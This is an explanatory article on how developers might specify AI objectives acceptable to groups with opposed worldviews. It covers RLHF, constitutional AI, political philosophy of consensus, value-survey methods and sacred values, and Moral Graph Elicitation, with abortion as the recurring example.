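# Eliciting value commitments from groups with opposed worldviews to specify AI objectives

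## Specifying an AI's objective when people disagree about values

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Developers train a system towards a target, and engineers call the mathematical form of that target an objective function. For an assistant such as a chatbot, the target begins as a collection of human judgements about good and bad answers, or as a document that describes how the assistant should behave. An objective specification is a statement, in any of these forms, of what developers train a system to do.

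People disagree about what a specification should contain. Many of these disagreements are harmless, such as whether answers should be long or short. Others come from contradictory moral and political outlooks, and a developer who trains a single model for a whole society cannot avoid those questions, because the model will respond to them somehow. Researchers therefore ask whether people on both sides of such a dispute could accept the same specification. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that calling a system aligned requires saying for whom, to what degree and by what standard.

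### How an assistant gets its objective

A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text, then trains it again to behave in a particular way, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe RLHF in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* Paid labellers compare or rank several possible outputs. The developer uses their comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts a score for any output. A learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. Values enter through the labellers' choices and through the instructions that a few company employees give them. These values are hard to identify afterwards because nobody can easily trace how one comparison affected a later answer.

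The other common method starts from a constitution, a written set of principles. In constitutional AI, a language model critiques and revises answers against those principles, and it also produces the comparisons that people would supply in RLHF. Anthropic has trained its Claude models with versions of this method since 2023. The current document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses it at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to construct training data. Anyone can read a constitution, which is an advantage over a mass of ratings. But Klingefjord and colleagues, writing about the shorter constitutions of 2024, object that the principles are vague and that several can apply to one answer with no way to tell which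 should prevail.

Neither method determines whose values the AI is given. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that either ethics experts or the affected public could write the constitution or choose the ratings. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, for example, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on principles that members of the American public had proposed and voted on.

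The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that a developer can't avoid choosing values by letting the system learn them from what large numbers of people do. Someone still has to decide whose behaviour counts, and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical. The way people act also doesn't establish how they ought to act, since they could be mistaken.

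Gabriel also doubts that developers can perfect the training method first and load any values they like later. Because reinforcement learning maximises a quantity, he suggests it may fit moral theories that do the same, such as utilitarianism, more easily than theories of rights, which prohibit certain acts whatever the total benefit. This matters for groups with opposed worldviews because one side in a moral dispute often holds such a prohibition, and a reward model that gives an act a low score does not prohibit it.

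### Value commitments and incompatible worldviews

A user might tell an AI assistant that she is pregnant and considering an abortion, and ask what she should do. Klingefjord and colleagues discuss a similar question from a user who calls herself a Christian girl. Two groups care about the reply. One believes that abortion kills a human being and that nobody should help bring one about. The other believes that the decision belongs to the pregnant woman and that nobody should pressure her either way. Each group wants the assistant to respect its view.

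Both beliefs are value commitments, meaning things that a person holds to be right or important and would defend with reasons. Preferences are weaker, so someone who likes a warm tone in an assistant can accept a dry one without feeling that she has betrayed anything. A factual belief, such as one about the medical risks of abortion, can be tested against evidence in a way that a value commitment cannot. Ratings don't distinguish between the three. A labeller who marks down an answer about abortion may object to its morality, doubt its medical claims or dislike its length, and the recorded comparison looks the same in each case.

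Gabriel gives further reasons not to build an objective from preferences alone. People sometimes prefer things that harm them. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of which are malicious. People who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they are entitled to.

Some researchers define values more narrowly. Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom values are criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, "it is open" is a practical criterion, while "it allows the intimacy we need" reflects what matters to her. On this definition, "pro-life" is an ideological commitment, and the value is something that underlies it. This distinction is useful to an interviewer, but many people who call themselves pro-life would say they are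 defending the position itself, and a specification that keeps only the softer underlying value may no longer describe them.

A worldview is a connected set of value commitments and factual beliefs that a group shares. Two worldviews can differ without conflicting, as when one prizes scholarship and another prizes craft. They are incompatible when both make demands on the same thing and it cannot meet both. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) gives the example of Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both faiths held that a ruler must uphold the true religion and repress heresy. Because there was only one ruler, their agreement about this duty made the conflict worse. Two groups are in much the same position when each wants the same AI model to uphold what it believes is the truth about abortion.

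Groups with opposed beliefs are therefore incompatible only where they ask the assistant to do conflicting things. Klingefjord and colleagues collected criteria from real users. One was to encourage the person to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and another was to help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. An assistant could do both in one reply. But if she then asks for the address of a clinic, the assistant can only give it or withhold it, so it cannot meet both groups' demands.

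### Three meanings of "acceptable to both sides"

In the weakest sense, a specification is "acceptable" if it states each side's view in a way that the side's own adherents recognise as correct. A specification that describes opponents of abortion as wanting to control women fails this test, but one that describes them as believing that abortion kills a human being may pass. The same document can faithfully state contradictory views, so this kind of acceptance is possible even in the hardest disputes, although it doesn't settle what the assistant should do about the clinic.

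Endorsement is a much stricter standard. People endorse an objective when they agree with it because it matches their beliefs. Two groups with incompatible worldviews cannot both endorse a specification that settles the point on which they conflict, though they may both endorse one that leaves that point open.

Accepting an objective as fair lies somewhere between endorsing it and merely putting up with it. A person agrees to live with an objective she would not have chosen because it treats her side justly, much as a voter accepts the result of an honest election that her side lost. Her reason is moral, unlike that of someone who goes along because resisting would be too hard.

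Representation, fairness and trust in the procedure each need separate evidence. Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants separately whether the process had represented them well and whether they thought the outcome fair, even if other participants had not judged their value the wisest. A group could find its views described accurately and still think the outcome unjust. It could also trust the procedure even though the final text describes its views badly.

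### Agreement among people who go on disagreeing

Rawls worked on the same problem for democratic institutions. He thought free citizens would always hold conflicting views about the meaning and purpose of life, and that only oppressive use of state power could keep them agreed on one. He hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people with opposed doctrines support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. In his model case, a religious believer supports the basic liberties because her faith teaches toleration, a follower of Kant or Mill supports them because of a liberal moral philosophy, and a third citizen supports them because he thinks the political values are sufficient in themselves.

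Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, which he compares to a treaty that two hostile states keep only while it serves their interests. His test is whether a side would still support the agreed principles if it became dominant. In an overlapping consensus, it would. Sixteenth-century religious toleration was a modus vivendi because it would have ended as soon as one faith became dominant. The same test applies to an AI specification. If one group took control of the company that trains the model, would it leave the passage on abortion as it stands? A group that accepts the passage only because it lacks the power to rewrite it has agreed to a modus vivendi, even if it says in a survey that it is satisfied.

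Rawls did not claim that an overlapping consensus is always possible. He also thought that agreement on principles is worthless unless people also agree on rules for weighing evidence when they apply those principles, which is hard for groups that distrust each other's sources.

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) asked how judges who disagree about basic values manage to decide cases. He argued that they often reach an incompletely theorised agreement, in which they agree on the ruling and a modest reason for it but leave the deeper theory alone. People can agree to protect endangered species although one of them believes in duties to nature, another wants stable ecosystems and another hopes for new medicines. Sunstein noted that Rawls was more interested in the opposite case, where people who disagree about particulars can agree on an abstraction.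 Such agreement may be thin. Sunstein observed that people know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Much of what the principle requires in particular cases is then decided by whoever applies it, often people who were never party to the agreement.

Constitutional AI leaves part of the interpretation of its principles to the model. Groups that disagree about abortion could both accept a principle such as "respect human life" and leave the model to decide, during a conversation, whether it covers a fetus.

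Ratings are closer to Sunstein's rulings, because labellers can prefer the same answer for different reasons. A court can often leave those reasons unsettled, but they matter for a reward model because it has to score answers that no labeller has seen. Suppose both groups like a reply that suggests the user talk to someone she trusts. The first group hopes that this person will dissuade her, and the second thinks that support will help her decide freely. The next user says that everyone she trusts would try to dissuade her. The two groups now want different replies, but no one could tell that from their ratings.

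### Fair principles in place of the true moral theory

Gabriel argues that the task is to find principles for AI that are widely held to be fair, rather than to find the correct moral theory and build it into the machine. Gabriel doubts that any current theory contains the whole truth, since the main Western candidates either have strongly counterintuitive results in known situations or leave too much undetermined. Even someone who knew the true theory could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold contrasting beliefs about value. Building AI on that theory anyway would impose it on people who reject it, and with a powerful technology that could become a form of domination.

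Gabriel considers three ways to find principles for AI. The first is to look for principles that already have worldwide support. Human rights are the strongest candidate, because people in many traditions defend them on different grounds. In his view, rights against harm are widely endorsed but give little guidance on what a system should aim for, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. The second is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel suggests that they would probably want safety and some human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. The third is to combine individual views through voting and public discussion.

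Gabriel avoids declaring a consensus too early. He cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but substantive disagreement over what they mean and how to apply them. A language model that helps draft such principles could hide such disagreement further. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that models may produce polished reconciliations where people still disagree.

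The argument is persuasive against imposing one doctrine, but it is itself based on the moral premise that people are free and equal and that nobody should impose values on them. Some groups reject that premise or interpret it differently. In the abortion case, the first group may reply that a fair procedure cannot justify helping with a killing. Gabriel wants the process to include everyone willing to cooperate, which leaves open what a developer owes to those who are unwilling.

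In a later paper, *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that goals such as "helpful, honest and harmless" give too little guidance, and that developers owe a justification to the people a system affects. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) find that RLHF, constitutional AI and crowdsourcing all fail to provide this justification where reasonable people disagree, because they don't give people enough grounds to believe morally controversial outputs or make those outputs politically legitimate.

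### From answers to actions to ultimate aims

How much agreement a specification needs depends on what the system does. Gabriel points out that people choose different principles for individuals, corporations and states, and would probably do the same for different forms of AI. LaCroix adds that conflicts of value grow as systems become more general and more widely deployed. LaCroix argues this from the structure of the problem rather than from measurements, but the abortion case supports it.

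When an assistant answers a contested question, it can state each group's view faithfully, give medical facts and leave the decision to the user. Members of both groups might accept that as fair, including some who wish it would argue their side.

An agent, a system that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, has fewer options. If the user asks it to book the procedure, it must either book it or refuse. A balanced summary of both positions is no longer a complete response, and people who accepted such a summary from the assistant have not agreed to either action. Members of the first group may regard booking the procedure as complicity, while members of the second see a refusal as replacing the woman's judgement with the developer's.

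The assistant could leave the user to decide whose interests count, but that question needs to be answered for a very powerful system whose aims could shape a whole society for a long time. Gabriel lists people not yet born and nonhuman animals among the open cases, and the two groups would also have to settle whether a fetus's interests count. He mentions one proposal for what such a system should aim at, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Both groups might agree to this aim, each expecting that better-informed people would come to share its view of abortion. At least one group would be wrong, and the agreement could end once the system reported its answer.

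## What surveys capture of a moral commitment

To write a specification that opposed groups might accept, a developer needs to know what each group is committed to. Surveys are the cheapest way to ask many people, and they produce numerical data that a developer can use in training. But the form of a question limits what respondents can express, and it often suits people with strong moral commitments least.

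### Ratings and sorted statements

Most value surveys use rating scales. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to compare the moral outlooks of liberals and conservatives, respondents rate how relevant certain considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. Items include whether someone suffered emotionally and whether someone showed a lack of respect for authority. Researchers average the answers into scores for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

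The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's value survey lists values such as equality, each with a short explanation. Respondents rate each one as a guiding principle in their lives, from "opposed to my values" to "of supreme importance", which produces a profile of what matters most to them. The World Values Survey, repeated in many countries since 1981, also asks about particular acts. For example, respondents rate abortion on a ten-point scale from never justifiable to always justifiable.

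A developer could use the first two instruments to check whether the labellers who rate a model's answers resemble the public, and could compare the model's answers on abortion with the range of opinion in a given country. None of these scores determines what an assistant should do. Someone who thinks abortion is never justifiable may still want the assistant to give accurate medical facts, or may want it to refuse to discuss the subject.

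As Baron and Leshner (2000) point out in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, ratings on scales like Schwartz's also don't clearly show what a person would give up for a value. Two people could both give life and freedom the highest mark and still disagree about whether the assistant should supply the address of a clinic. Baron and Leshner also cite an American survey in which 89% of respondents believed in free speech for all, whatever their views, but only 29% would let Nazi or Ku Klux Klan groups speak on public television. These answers may not be contradictory, since a person can support free speech without thinking it includes a right to airtime. But a developer who saw only the first figure would probably misjudge what the public wants.

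Two people can mean opposite things by the same word in a survey. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives the example of security, which many people associate with gun control and others with being able to defend themselves with a gun. If both groups rate security highly, the survey records agreement even though they disagree about what security means. The paper suggests splitting the item into "public security" and "personal security". This would help, but researchers can only do it if they already know about the disagreement.

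Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson proposed in the 1930s, deals with part of this problem. The researcher collects statements from a debate, such as "an assistant should never help anyone end a pregnancy", and each participant sorts them onto a grid from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement. The researcher then uses factor analysis, a statistical method for finding patterns in correlations, to group participants whose whole sorts are similar, whereas survey researchers usually use it to group questions. The result is a small number of shared viewpoints, each with its own typical ordering of the statements.

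Q methodology is useful for writing a faithful statement of each side's view, because it preserves how a group's beliefs fit together. A developer could also look for statements that rank highly in every viewpoint. However, Q studies usually involve few participants and can't establish how common a viewpoint is. The grid on which participants sort statements also has only a few places at each end, so a participant with five convictions she considers equally binding may have to rank some below others.

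### How developers and the public rank values

The choice of respondents matters as well as the choice of survey. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, adapted Schwartz's survey to AI and gave it to three groups. After removing inattentive respondents, they kept 516 of 743 people selected to match the US census, 607 of 755 crowdworkers and 140 of 175 people who work on AI. Participants chose the five most important of twelve values for AI systems, rated some of them in scenarios such as a clinic that uses AI to predict disease, and decided what developers should do when two values conflict. For example, they chose between privacy and performance when collecting less sensitive data would protect privacy but might make a system's predictions less accurate.

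In the census-matched sample, 76% put safety among their top five values, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. AI practitioners were less likely to choose safety and performance and more likely to choose fairness, dignity and inclusiveness. They also rated most of the values as less important than the public did. Politics accounts for some of the gap, since 52% of the practitioners described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the public sample. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political difference explains about 27% of the gap over fairness.

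The crowdworkers' priorities were close to the public's, which is mildly reassuring because crowdworkers often supply the ratings for training. All three groups put safety before autonomy, and privacy before performance. They disagreed most about whether to put fairness before performance, on which the public sample split almost evenly. Liberal-leaning respondents were more likely to put fairness first, but the scenario and all the background variables together explained only 8% of the variation in these answers, so a respondent's politics would not help much in predicting her choice.

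These results probably understate the disagreement that matters for an AI assistant. Jakesch and colleagues didn't study whether the groups meant the same thing by "fairness". They ran the survey before ChatGPT appeared, using scenarios about medical predictions, loans, advertising and film recommendations. No respondent had to decide what an assistant should tell a pregnant woman. Most of the practitioners answered an open call on Twitter, so they may not be typical of the people who build AI systems.

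### Forced choices and the Moral Machine

In a pairwise comparison, a respondent sees two options and picks one. Developers collect RLHF data this way and can train a reward model directly on the choices, which they cannot do with a profile of someone's values. If the options differ in several features, a researcher can also estimate how much weight people give each feature.

The best-known attempt to collect public values for machines by this method is described by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*. They built a website that showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash. The car could stay on course or swerve, and the visitor chose which group of characters would die. The scenes varied in nine respects:

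- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or less fit
- high or low social status
- crossing legally or illegally
- passengers or pedestrians
- staying on course or swerving

The website collected 39.61 million decisions from more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. For each feature, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often people spared characters who had it, averaging over everything else in the scene. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones.

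Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their pattern of preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster, which consisted of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence, had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women and fit people. Among the nearly 493,000 visitors who answered questions about themselves, neither politics nor religion reversed any preference. This is not strong evidence of agreement between worldviews, because few political or religious doctrines cover when a car should swerve. The sample was also self-selected, as Awad and colleagues acknowledge.

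Visitors to the site could not ask the car to ignore a feature. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned some to choose which of two groups to save, as on the site, and gave the others a third option of treating both groups' lives equally. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of people without the third option saved the women, while 97.9% of people with it chose equal treatment.

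The new option might have been popular only because its wording did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it in a second study, so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only matters such as the number of lives at stake over one that also considered who the people were.

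The Moral Machine team disputed part of this. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues note that the change of wording between the first two studies reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. They also had unpublished data from a page with one slider for each feature and equal treatment at the midpoint. The 585,531 visitors who had moved at least one slider still favoured humans, larger numbers, the young and people crossing legally. For gender and fitness, where the original preference had been weak, the most common answer was equal treatment. Only social status produced a clear gap, with people favouring high-status characters in the scenes but asking for equal treatment on the slider.

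The slider results are inconclusive because each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, and that starting position may have influenced where she left it. The two methods still gave different results on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted children and elderly people treated equally, while slider users leaned towards saving the young.

The evidence on gender shows fairly clearly that a forced choice can make people appear to hold a value they don't. Most people seem to have favoured women only because they had to choose, and would rather the car did not decide by gender. A developer who had seen only the forced answers would have concluded that nearly nine in ten people want cars to favour women.

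The same thing could happen when labellers compare two replies to the pregnant user, one urging her to continue the pregnancy and the other to end it. A labeller who thinks the assistant should urge neither still has to pick one, and the reward model then learns a preference for that kind of pressure. A developer can reduce the risk by letting labellers reject both replies, or mark a difference between them as one the assistant should ignore. The wording of these options needs testing too, since people may choose an agreeable middle option to avoid a hard question.

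### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people refuse to compare certain values with ordinary goods. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely or transcendently significant, so that its members may not compare it with ordinary goods or trade it for them. Other researchers call these protected values. A taboo trade-off sets such a value against an ordinary one, usually money. Selling votes, babies or human organs would be a taboo trade-off for most Americans, though Tetlock and colleagues expected free-market libertarians to object less and Marxists to object even to many routine sales.

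Their explanation is that being willing to compare is already a kind of betrayal. A mother who names even a very high price for her child shows that she doesn't understand what being a mother involves. In two of their experiments, people responded to such trade-offs with moral outrage and with "moral cleansing", acts that reaffirm their loyalty to the value. The theory also predicts that merely thinking about a taboo trade-off makes people feel tainted, and more so the longer they think about it. Fiske and Tetlock (1997) observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people find the very request to price their children or their loyalty to their country morally offensive. A long questionnaire full of such comparisons could therefore drive away the respondents whose commitments the researcher most needs to understand.

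*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested how people respond when someone offers to pay for a compromise over a sacred value. The researchers surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They first separated absolutists from people who opposed compromise but did not rule it out. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists, who believed that giving up part of the Land of Israel was never permissible, however great the benefit to the Jewish people.

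Each participant then read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the basic version of one experiment with settlers, Israel gave up 99% of the West Bank in return for a treaty and two states. A sweetened version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years. In a symbolic version, the Palestinians also gave up any claim to their right of return, which is sacred to them. The basic version already ruled out Israel absorbing any refugees, so this concession gave the settlers little or no practical benefit.

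Settlers and students who were not absolutists objected less to the sweetened deal, as an economist would expect. But the money made absolutist settlers, students and refugees angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Promising a life of peace and prosperity instead of money did not help either. Symbolic concessions reduced the hostility. Among the Palestinian students, an Israeli concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. It didn't make participants more confident that the deal would work, so they were apparently not responding to a better chance of peace.

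The deals were hypothetical, and participants reported how they felt rather than acting. But they had a real stake in the conflict, and the pattern appeared on both sides. In a 2018 newsletter of the Library of Social Science, Atran reports that material offers can also backfire this way among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

### Why an exchange rate is invalid for these respondents

Analysts who infer weights from choices usually assume that people add up the good and bad features of each option. For a deal that gives up an amount of land *L* and brings in an amount of money *M*, the simplest formula is

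value of the deal = −*aL* + *bM*

where *a* and *b* are the weights that the analyst estimates. The ratio *a*/*b* is an exchange rate, the amount of money that would make up for losing one unit of land. This works tolerably well for a settler who would give up land at some price. For an absolutist, adding money made the deal worse, so *b* would have to be negative. Yet she would presumably welcome the same money if no land were attached to it, which makes *b* positive. No single number can describe her, because the meaning of the money depends on what it is supposed to buy.

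Statistical software will estimate an exchange rate between money and a moral commitment even when some respondents refuse to trade one for the other. Suppose that including money in a deal makes half the respondents ten percentage points more willing to accept it and the other half, the absolutists, ten points less willing. The analyst would find an average effect of zero, even though money changed every respondent's willingness. An estimate for the absolutists alone would not work as an exchange rate either, because it would imply that the other side could win them over by offering less money.

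A developer could make the same mistake with ratings of an AI agent. Some opponents of abortion might prefer an agent that books the procedure courteously to one that books it rudely. If the reward model scores courtesy and booking separately and adds the scores, it could learn that enough courtesy makes up for the booking. The raters expressed no such view, since every option they saw included an act they reject.

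Protected values may be less absolute than they first appear. Baron and Leshner read 50 students a list of 13 acts, such as cutting down an old-growth forest, and on average the students called 57% of them unacceptable no matter how great the benefit. When the interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would justify these acts, they could do so in about half of the cases. In later experiments, people were less likely to treat a value as absolute when the harm was small or improbable. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are open to challenge. However, the students changed only 10% of their absolute answers after this questioning, and opposition to destroying a forest isn't comparable to many people's beliefs about abortion.

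Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when someone redescribes it as a routine decision or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. But *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* found that people with strong protected values about the environment were unaffected by how the researchers described the outcomes, while people with few such values were easily influenced. Some absolute answers are probably careless overstatements and others are settled convictions, and a survey cannot distinguish them with a single question.

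Survey designers can at least ask whether any benefit would justify violating a commitment before asking how much would, as Ginges and colleagues did. They can then ask people who say no whether they would also reject small or unlikely violations. If these people would, the developer should record a prohibition rather than invent a very large weight, which would cause its own problems in a reward function.

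### Refusals and protest answers

Economists encountered the same difficulty in contingent valuation, a method in which they ask people what they would pay for a public good, such as preserving a forest. Some respondents refuse to name a figure, or answer zero even though they care a lot about the forest. Economists call these protest answers.

Analysts usually detect protest zeros by asking respondents why they would pay nothing to protect a forest. A respondent who can't afford to pay, or who has no interest in the forest, has given a genuine zero, while one who writes that nobody should put a price on nature is protesting. Other answers, such as that the logging company should pay, require the analyst's judgement. A respondent who says this might value the forest highly and object only to paying for it herself.

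Many analysts then drop the protest answers, which can change the result. Suppose 100 people answer a survey, of whom 60 offer $50 each, 20 give a genuine zero and 20 protest. If the analyst counts the protests as zeros, the average is $30. If she drops them, it rises to $37.50. If she takes the protesters to mean that the forest has infinite value, the average is infinite whatever the other 80 people say, as Baron and Leshner point out.

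The $37.50 figure describes only people who were willing to put a price on the forest, though it looks like the most reasonable of the three. If the protesters share a religion or a political outlook, the analyst has removed a worldview from the sample. Baron and Leshner note that researchers have also tried to avoid protests by asking yes-or-no questions about a fixed amount. Fewer people leave these questions blank, but the answers can hide the same objection, because a person who refuses on principle to accept any sum for the loss of the forest gives the same "no" as someone who wants more money.

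AI developers face a similar decision when labellers skip a comparison or reject both answers. If they discard those cases, they train the reward model only on the judgements of people who found the comparison acceptable. On most topics this probably does little harm. On abortion, the missing judgements may come mostly from one side, so the developer should at least count them and check who withheld them before deciding whether to discard them. Some people refuse as a political act, and better wording is unlikely to persuade them to answer.

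### When choices and reasons conflict

A survey can also ask people to explain their choices, and the explanations don't always match what the choices suggest. Suppose a resident votes for a wind farm. An analyst who looks only at the vote might infer that she values the environment, but she writes that the village needs the income.

Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Value preferences estimation and disambiguation in hybrid participatory systems*, compared ways of handling conflicts between people's choices and the values in their written reasons, using data from a large survey about the transition to new sources of energy. They start from a philosophical claim that valuing something affects how a person deliberates. If she chose by weighing her values, those values should appear in the reasons she gives. Their methods therefore prioritize the values in her written reasons over those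 inferred from her choice alone. They also propose that software detect these conflicts and select participants for further questions.

Dealing with the conflicts explicitly improved the estimates of individuals' values, but the procedure for selecting whom to question did not do substantially better than similar existing methods. So the evidence supports paying attention to people's reasons, but does not yet support using this procedure to follow up on them.

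The reasons people give don't always deserve priority, because people may write what sounds respectable and software can misread what they write. In the Moral Machine data, visitors favoured high-status characters in their choices but rejected that preference when they could state a policy directly. Their choices may better predict how they would act in an emergency, but the stated policy seems more relevant to specifying an objective, because people can reasonably want a machine to be less biased than they are. Baron and Leshner make the related argument that people may want public policy to follow the values they hold on reflection, even if their own behaviour falls short.

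Written reasons can also show whether people object on factual or moral grounds, which a rating mixes together. A developer then knows whether to correct a medical claim or recognise a moral disagreement.

Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025) complain in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* that many methods for ranking values, including Schwartz's survey, give little insight into people's justifications. A comment box is an easy way to add some of that insight. But a respondent may write only "pro-life" or "my body, my choice", and no one is there to ask what she means.

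## Interviews that look for the values behind a position

An interviewer can ask what a respondent means by "pro-life", but interviewing thousands of people is expensive. In Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues published in 2024, a chatbot conducts the interviews. Participants then compare the values identified in the interviews, and the researchers combine these judgements into a graph that a developer could use to train a model.

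### How a chatbot writes a values card

Each participant first picks a question that someone might ask an assistant. The 2024 study offered three, from the Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and someone who wants a description of the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The participant then tells the GPT-4 chatbot what the assistant should consider in its reply.

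Participants often begin with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot may then ask what good the rule protects, when they have lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it. In each case it asks what they, or the person they admire, paid attention to when choosing. Klingefjord and colleagues call these criteria attentional policies. They then drop any that are only instrumental, in line with Charles Taylor's definition of values.

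A values card consists of a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of attentional policies. For example, the policies on a card called "Igniting Curiosity" are to look for signs of genuine curiosity and for chances to guide the user towards her passions. Cards are more precise than the single words in a value survey. Two people who both prize honesty could have different cards if one attends to the limits of her evidence and the other to whether her words feel true to herself.

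Software then looks for duplicates. When a new card resembles an existing one, a language model judges whether people following the two cards would pay attention to exactly the same things. If so, the participant sees the existing card instead of her own and says how well it represents her. In the study, 95% of participants felt that their final card represented them well.

### From stories to a graph

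The cards alone don't determine which value should prevail, so the researchers connect them with edges. An edge is an arrow from one card to another that records broad agreement that the second value is wiser than the first in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. Here, "wiser" means that a person who has learned to choose by the second value no longer needs the first, because the second clarifies what was important about the first or balances it with something else that matters.

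Few people could apply this definition to two lists of attentional policies, so GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who moves from one value to the other. In one story, the narrator relies on discipline and ends up exhausted. After talking with a friend about astronomy, the narrator spends hours reading about it without needing discipline, and concludes that curiosity is a better route to achievement. Participants are asked whether the narrator became wiser, and can answer yes, no or not sure. If most say yes and few disagree, the researchers add an edge.

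Suppose the interviews about abortion produced four cards. "Scripture" focuses on what the user's religion teaches about the act, "Autonomy" on whether she can decide without pressure, "Mentors" on experienced people in her life who could advise her, and "Conscience" on how each option fits her own faith and conscience. Fifteen people vote on each story. The cards and all the votes below are invented.

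| Story moves from | To | Yes | No | Not sure | Edge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripture | Mentors | 11 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Autonomy | Mentors | 10 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Mentors | Conscience | 12 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Scripture | Autonomy | 6 | 7 | 2 | No |

Klingefjord and colleagues rank the cards with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. The algorithm models someone who wanders around the graph. At each step she follows an arrow with a probability of 85%, and otherwise jumps to a random card. If a card has no outgoing arrow, she always jumps. A card's score is the share of time she spends on it. In this example, "Conscience" scores 41%, "Mentors" 34%, and "Scripture" and "Autonomy" 12.5% each.

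"Mentors" received 21 yes votes and "Conscience" only 12, so a simple count would have put "Mentors" first. PageRank favours "Conscience" because that card also inherits support from the cards below it. But nobody in the example compared "Conscience" with "Scripture" directly. A participant could think that consulting a pastor improves on reading scripture alone and still deny that a user's conscience may overrule scripture. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume such judgements carry over from one step to the next, and that this assumption needs more research.

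### The trial with 500 Americans

The researchers recruited 500 people who matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The chatbot produced a card for 97% of participants, and the final graph, with duplicates removed, had 85 values and 100 edges. In the survey that followed, 89.1% said they felt well represented, and about three quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants.

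Participants also saw where their value ended up in the graph, next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. An appendix to the paper presents this figure as evidence that people endorsed the winning value over their own, but people can accept a result as fair without endorsing it.

An earlier account of the same trial, *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute, where the three researchers work. It reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that the values they had submitted and voted for were their own, and that they trusted the process more. Democrats gained more respect for other participants. The institute also reports many cases in which Republicans and Democrats chose different values but agreed that a third was wiser than either.

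The evidence for agreement between the parties on particular edges is weaker than this suggests. To find these cases, the institute searched the data for one Republican and one Democrat who had each voted for the same third value. Such pairs could exist even if most Republicans disagreed. The rule for adding edges doesn't require support from both parties either. In the first row of the invented table, the 11 yes votes could come from all eight Democrats and only three of seven Republicans. Group-aware consensus, which multiplies the rates of agreement in each group, would reveal that split. The real vote counts were probably about this small. Each participant judged three stories, so 500 people cast about 1,500 votes, or at most 15 per edge on average.

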